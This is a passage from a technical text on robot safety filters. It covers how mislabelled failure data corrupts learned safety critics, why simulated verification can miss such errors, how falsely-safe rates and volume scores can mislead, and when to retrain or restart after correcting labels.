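Missed failures are harder to spot in published results. In one of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tests, a surgical robot had to avoid obstacles using camera images, and every recorded violation happened when the critic had not triggered the recovery policy. They attribute this to the quality of the critic. A neural network labeled the robot's collisions from its joint positions and other sensor data, so missed failures are one possible cause, along with the images and the five-step reach that the settings imply.

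## Finding and repairing label errors after training

Training a critic produces new evidence about its labels. If a safety filter keeps stopping a robot for no visible reason, we can use the critic's own policy to find the label that caused the stops. Missed failures are harder to find, because the critic and its usual tests rely on the same labels.

### Tracing an unsafe verdict to a label

If a state has a negative safety value, every path from it includes a negative margin. Discounting can only raise values, so this holds with discounting too. Following one path is therefore enough to find a label that contributes to the negative value. The following procedure is derived from the backup, not from an experiment.

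1. Collect states that the critic rates as unsafe, preferably ones where the filter has intervened in practice.
2. From each state, follow the action with the highest safety value at every step, and record the state with the lowest margin on the way.
3. Look up the failure label behind that margin. With a fitted margin function, this means checking the training images that most resemble the recorded state. Treat neighbouring frames of one recording as a single label.
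4. Count how many of the collected states lead to each label, and recheck the label with the highest count first.

With γ = 0.99 and margins of +1 and −1, 68 steps per path are enough, because a failure further away can't make the value negative.

In the earlier fork example, the car can't stop before the two lanes rejoin. Four states, r1 to r4, lead up to the fork a. A lorry blocks the left lane b. The right lane c is free but is wrongly labelled a failure. On a separate road without exits, x1 leads to x2 and then to x3, where there is a correctly labelled barrier. The critic rates all ten states as unsafe. At a, both lanes have a value of −1, so the values don't favour either lane. We assume the policy turns left.

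| Round | Traced to b | Traced to c | Traced to x3 | Label checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | b | correct |
| 2 | confirmed | 6 | 3 | c | spurious |
| 3 | confirmed | corrected | 3 | x3 | correct |

After round 1, the reviewer lowers the margin at b from −1 to −2 and reruns the undiscounted backup. The right lane now has the higher value, so the policy turns right and the trace leads to c. Correcting c makes six of the ten states safe.

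Lowering the margins of confirmed failures also shows where more checking is pointless. A value of −2 means that every path meets a confirmed failure, so correcting other labels cannot make the state safe. A value of −1 means that some path avoids all confirmed failures, so the state's classification as unsafe depends on labels that nobody has rechecked.

The counts give only a rough ranking. In round 1, c had a count of one, although correcting it would have freed six states. Finding the exact number of states a correction would free requires running the backup with and without the label, which takes little compute for ten states but a lot for a neural network. With a learned critic, a planner could instead search the world model for paths around the confirmed failures.

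Sometimes the path has no negative margin. This could not happen if the values were exact, so the error is in the critic and relabelling won't help. The critic may have an approximation error or a value left over from earlier training.

### Why a missed failure passes verification

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, describe a common way to verify a learned safety value. They draw random states that the value function rates as safe, simulate the system from each one under the policy it implies, and record the smallest margin in each run. If any run fails, they raise the threshold for counting a state as safe to the highest safety value among the starting states of the failed runs, then draw a new sample. They stop when every run in a sample passes, usually after three or four rounds.

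The sample size N determines the guarantee:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

With probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states above the final threshold are then unsafe. For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula requires 4,806 runs, which a simulator can do quickly.

The margin function that trained the critic also determines whether a simulated run failed, so these runs can miss labelling errors. Suppose a labeller has marked a pothole as safe, and the critic has learned the resulting safety values perfectly. A simulated car drives through the pothole, its smallest margin is +1, and the run passes. Every other run from an approved state also passes, because a positive safety value means that the policy can keep these margins positive. More runs only raise confidence that the car avoids the labelled failure set, which wrongly excludes the pothole.

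This kind of verification finds errors in the value function and its policy. To find a missed label, someone has to judge the runs by evidence that was not used to assign the labels.

### Runs with an independent judge

Weighing the bag of Skittles before and after each run would reveal a lost Skittle wherever it had rolled. A force sensor in the gripper could record a squeeze that leaves no visible bruise on the tomato. A second person watching the same camera view would have the same blind spots. In the hardware test in *When World Models Lie*, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan, and the run failed if the tomato landed outside the bin, which is easy to judge independently.

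The starting states should be a random sample of those the critic classifies as safe. In some runs, the safety policy should control the robot throughout, because it can steer into a missed failure, such as the trench beside the parked lorry, that the main controller might never reach.

Physical runs are expensive, and finding a missed failure means causing an accident. Foam obstacles and low speeds reduce the damage, although changing the speed also changes which states are unsafe. If the threshold is fixed in advance, 59 independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such runs fail. This is a much weaker claim than the one from simulation above, but it concerns real failures.

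### Falsely safe rates need a denominator

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report several measures in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, including learned volume and verified volume. The learned volume is the share of the tested state space that the value function rates as safe. The verified volume is the share that remains after raising the threshold until at most 1% of the approved states fail, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated each measure from 100,000 samples and repeated the training with five random seeds.

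In one task, a simulated quadrotor had to fly through a gate in a wall. Failure was unavoidable from most random starting states, because gravity would soon push the quadrotor past its speed limit.

| Method | Learned volume | Verified volume | Failing states rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 3.73% | 3.65% | 0.14% |
| DeepReachMPC | 2.06% | 0% | 1.95% |
| Reinforcement learning baseline | 67.67% | 0% | 67.67% |

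Anyone who relies on a filter needs to know what share of the states it approves fail. For DeepReachMPC, an existing neural method, that share is more than nine in ten. Its error rate is only 1.95%, but this is measured over all failing states, which make up more than 99% of the space under its policy. The failing states it approves therefore cover about 1.94% of the whole space, while the method rates only 2.06% of the space as safe. For the method of Feng and colleagues, roughly 3.5% of approved states fail.

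The rate can also mislead in the other direction. In a test with two cars in a narrow passage, every starting state was safe by construction. The method failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. No starting state counted as correctly unsafe, so the rate was 286/(286 + 0) = 100%. The verified volume for those starting states was also 100%.

These measures also count a state as failing even if a better policy could have saved it, since each method's own policy controls the runs. They all rely on the failure set being correct. In these tests the simulator defined that set by formula, so it had no label errors. With a learned margin function, a verified volume of 3.65% could include any number of failure states that the function missed.

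### Errors too small for a volume score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, tested four methods on a system with 40 state variables, 39 of which the controller can influence. The true boundary between safe and unsafe states is known for this system, so they compared the learned boundaries with it on 100 two-dimensional slices of the state space. They also calculated two volume scores from a million random starting states. The first was the overlap between the predicted safe set and the set of states that the controller kept safe, divided by their union. The second was the share of states predicted to be safe that failed.

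| | MPC-DeepReach | Contract2Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap divided by union | 0.983 | 0.963 |
| Approved states that failed | 0.25% | 3.04% |
| Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves | 72% | 27% |
| Slices with no boundary at all | 9% | 0% |

MPC-DeepReach had the best volume scores of the four methods, but on 9% of the slices it put every state into one class. Lee and colleagues explain that such slices occupy a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space. Their own method drew better boundaries but approved twelve times as large a share of failing states, so we can't tell from the boundary measure alone which critic is safer. Each slice varies the uncontrolled variable together with a group of the others and holds the rest constant, so the 72% figure doesn't measure how much of the whole boundary is wrong.

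A volume score can fail to reveal a missed label in the same way. Suppose a hazard exists only when each of 40 variables is in the upper half of its range. The hazard fills 0.5⁴⁰ of the space, or about one part in a trillion. A million random samples will almost certainly miss it, but a robot whose task takes it into that region will encounter it every day.

Simulated runs can understate how many unsafe states a method rates as safe, even in three dimensions. Jang and Xiao compared learned safety values for a simulated car with an accurate grid solution. One existing method, OCR, rated some unsafe states as safe in every scene they tested. But in its worst setting, only 1.1% of the runs from states it rated as safe ended in a collision.

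The trainer can supplement random samples with slices through known hazards, holding the rest of the scene constant, varying position and speed around an obstacle, and plotting the sign of V. If the plot shows no unsafe region around an object that should have one, the cause may be a missed label. Bad training can also produce this result, as in the 40-variable test, where the failure set was correct.

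### When the labels are right

If the critic approved a state and the robot followed the safety policy, but the independent judge reports a failure, the recording of the run helps narrow down the cause.

| At the moment of failure | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Positive margin, and similar training images have safe labels | Missed failure labels |
| Positive margin, although similar training images have failure labels | The fit of the margin function, or images that look alike |
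| Negative margin, but the world model had predicted something else | The world model |
| Negative margin, and the predictions were accurate | The critic's training, or a discount factor that is too low |

*When World Models Lie* tests signals for the third row. In simulation, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The simulator had labelled collisions correctly, but the world model's training data did not include the patch. Seo and colleagues use disagreement between several networks to recognise unfamiliar states. In this test, the disagreement stayed low until the car crashed, because all the networks made the same wrong prediction. A second signal, the difference between the critic's value and its own backup target, stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, because the critic had learned from the same faulty model.

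The distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image rose sharply. A filter that used this distance to lower its safety values steered the car away from the obstacle. Tests on the real arm replayed failed throws in which the world model received old images. The same filter prevented twice as many of these failures as the best of the other filters.

Prediction error alone can't show whether the model caused an accident. In one hardware run, the error jumped when the tomato bounced harmlessly around in the dustpan. The error can also be small when the model is at fault, because the network that condenses the images may drop an obstacle. The predicted and observed latent states then both lack the obstacle and can match perfectly.

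Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied this loss of information in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They simulated a ball in a maze with a block visible to the camera, and built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so the same proposed action was safe in one and led to a contact in the other. They compared three latent representations, setting each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

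| Source of the latent state | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0% | 30.2% | 96–97% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 10% | 31.8% | 94–96% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16.1% | 44–46% |

With the first latent state, the filter classified both scenes in every pair the same way, although the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter can distinguish scenes that are identical in its inputs, so relabelling can't fix this. The separate network helped because it used the images directly.

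Mootz and colleagues sorted latent states into 100 groups and actions into nine, which gives 900 state-action cells. The overlap in the last column is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe examples to accept no hazards.

Spurious labels can also produce a high overlap. The cells averaged about 90 safe examples each. At Gemini's spurious rate of 4.8%, with independent errors, a cell of that size would have a 99% chance of containing at least one false hazard, even if the latent state separated the cases perfectly. Scene pairs are the better test when the labels are in doubt, because someone can check a few hundred pairs individually.

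The study also had a real labeling error. The training labels included contacts during braking but left out those that happened earlier, while the ball was being pushed. Mootz and colleagues corrected the labels before the evaluation but did not retrain. The filters still accepted only about 2% of the hazards, because their guarantee holds however badly the classifier is trained, as long as the labels used to set the threshold are correct. The error may have made the filters reject more safe actions, but the study doesn't measure this. The filters are classifiers without a minimum-based backup.

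### Old values survive a correction

Correcting a label changes the margin, so the critic has to learn new safety values. A trainer can restart from V = ℓ or continue from the old values. The better choice depends on whether the correction raises or lowers the margin.

Return to the row of five states where the system can stop in s2, and suppose a labeller had wrongly marked s2 as a failure. Its safety value is −1. After the correction, the undiscounted backup for s2 is

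V(s2) = min{ +1, max(−1, −1) } = −1

The first −1 inside the maximum is the old value of s2, because stopping leads back to s2. That value is one of the extra solutions of the undiscounted equation, so the correction has no effect, however long training continues.

With discounting, the backup for stopping in s2 becomes V ← (1 − γ) + γV. Each sweep, meaning one backup of every state, shrinks the gap between V and +1 by the factor γ. The gap starts at 2, so after n sweeps

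V = 1 − 2γⁿ

This is positive once γⁿ is below one half. At γ = 0.99 that takes 69 sweeps, and at γ = 0.9999 about 6,900. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 needs 105 sweeps at γ = 0.99. A trainer who stops after 50 sweeps might conclude that the label made no difference.

An old −1 persists like this only if the freed states cannot reach states that already have correct positive values. In the fork example, the corrected lane c leads to d, which was always safe, so even without discounting, c recovers in the first sweep, a in the second and r1 in the sixth.

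Adding a missed failure works faster. The margin drops to −1, and the minimum carries this into the state's value in the first sweep, whatever the old value was. Each further sweep carries the change one time step back. For the car at 20 m/s, the earliest state from which it can no longer stop is about four seconds before the obstacle, so correcting the whole unsafe region takes about 60 sweeps at 15 steps a second. Until then, the critic rates some states as safe from which the car can no longer stop in time.

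### When to restart

It is safe to continue training from the old values after adding failure labels. If the old values were exact, they are at least as high as the new exact values in every state, because lowering margins never raises V. After one sweep, the values lie between the new V and the new ℓ, and from there even the undiscounted backup reaches the new V.

After failure labels are removed, the old values are too low, and the undiscounted backup can get stuck below the right solution. It is better to restart from V = ℓ, at least for the states that had negative values, since the other states were already safe and remain so. The discounted backup converges to the right solution from any starting point, so restarting it only saves time.

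For a neural network, starting again with a low discount factor has a similar effect. At γ = 0, the discounted backup returns ℓ. At γ = 0.85, where AnySafe's training began, an old value of −1 turns positive after five sweeps. Raising γ again then lowers the values towards the new solution. The trainer also has to update any margins stored with old training data, or training will keep reintroducing the wrong label.

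After a restart, the values start from ℓ and are too high until the backup has finished, so the unfinished critic will approve dangerous states. The old critic should stay in the filter until then. If there are both missed failures to add and spurious failure labels to remove, the trainer can make the corrections in two stages. The first stage adds the missed failures, continues training from the old values, and puts the resulting critic into the filter. This critic is overcautious but approves no dangerous states, unless it has errors unrelated to these labels. The second stage removes the spurious labels and restarts the backup from ℓ.

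Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) use a similar order in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, for robots whose surroundings change while they move. A new obstacle changes the margin in the same way as adding a missed failure, and removing an obstacle changes it in the same way as correcting a spurious label. The first phase of their method only lowers values, and continues until the robot can stay within the safe set from every state in it. The set may grow again in the second phase. They prove that no update increases the number of falsely safe states while the environment stays the same.

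Their second phase starts from the low values, whereas a restart from ℓ starts from the high ones. Once the safe set is sound, further updates keep it sound, so the robot can use the value function during the second phase. But the theorem only guarantees that the final set lies inside the true safe set. If a corrected label makes an isolated lay-by safe, but all the old values there are equally low, no action leads to a higher value and the update still marks the lay-by as unsafe. In a test with two obstacles, their basic method, which skips the first phase, produced a more cautious value function than a calculation from scratch.

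Growing the safe set works well when the freed states border it. In one simulation, a drone had to stay within the space its camera had already seen, so unseen space counted as failure. As the camera revealed more free space, the basic method added it to the safe set, and the drone found a way over an obstacle. The drone got stuck when it used a comparison method with a fixed backup manoeuvre.

Tonkens and colleagues also offer a faster variant, HJ-Patch, which updates only states near the boundary where values are falling. It can add a missed failure but can't remove a spurious one, because its safe set never grows. In a simulation where a wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it drove, HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. Recalculating from scratch was too slow to prevent a crash.

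The robot also crashed when it combined safety functions that had been calculated separately for each obstacle. Repairing a missed failure in the same way, by computing a value for the new failure alone and taking the minimum of that and the old V, misses traps like the fork with both lanes blocked. Jang and Xiao tested a version with exact values for each obstacle, and it still misclassified states in every setting with several obstacles.

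The guarantees of Tonkens and colleagues require known dynamics, a correct failure set and a grid, and the grid limits them to small systems. They also cover the accuracy of the value function rather than the safety of the robot. If a new obstacle makes the robot's current state unsafe, the critic may become accurate too late to prevent a failure. The same can happen when a label is corrected, so an operator should move the robot to a state that is safe under both the old and the new labels before switching critics.
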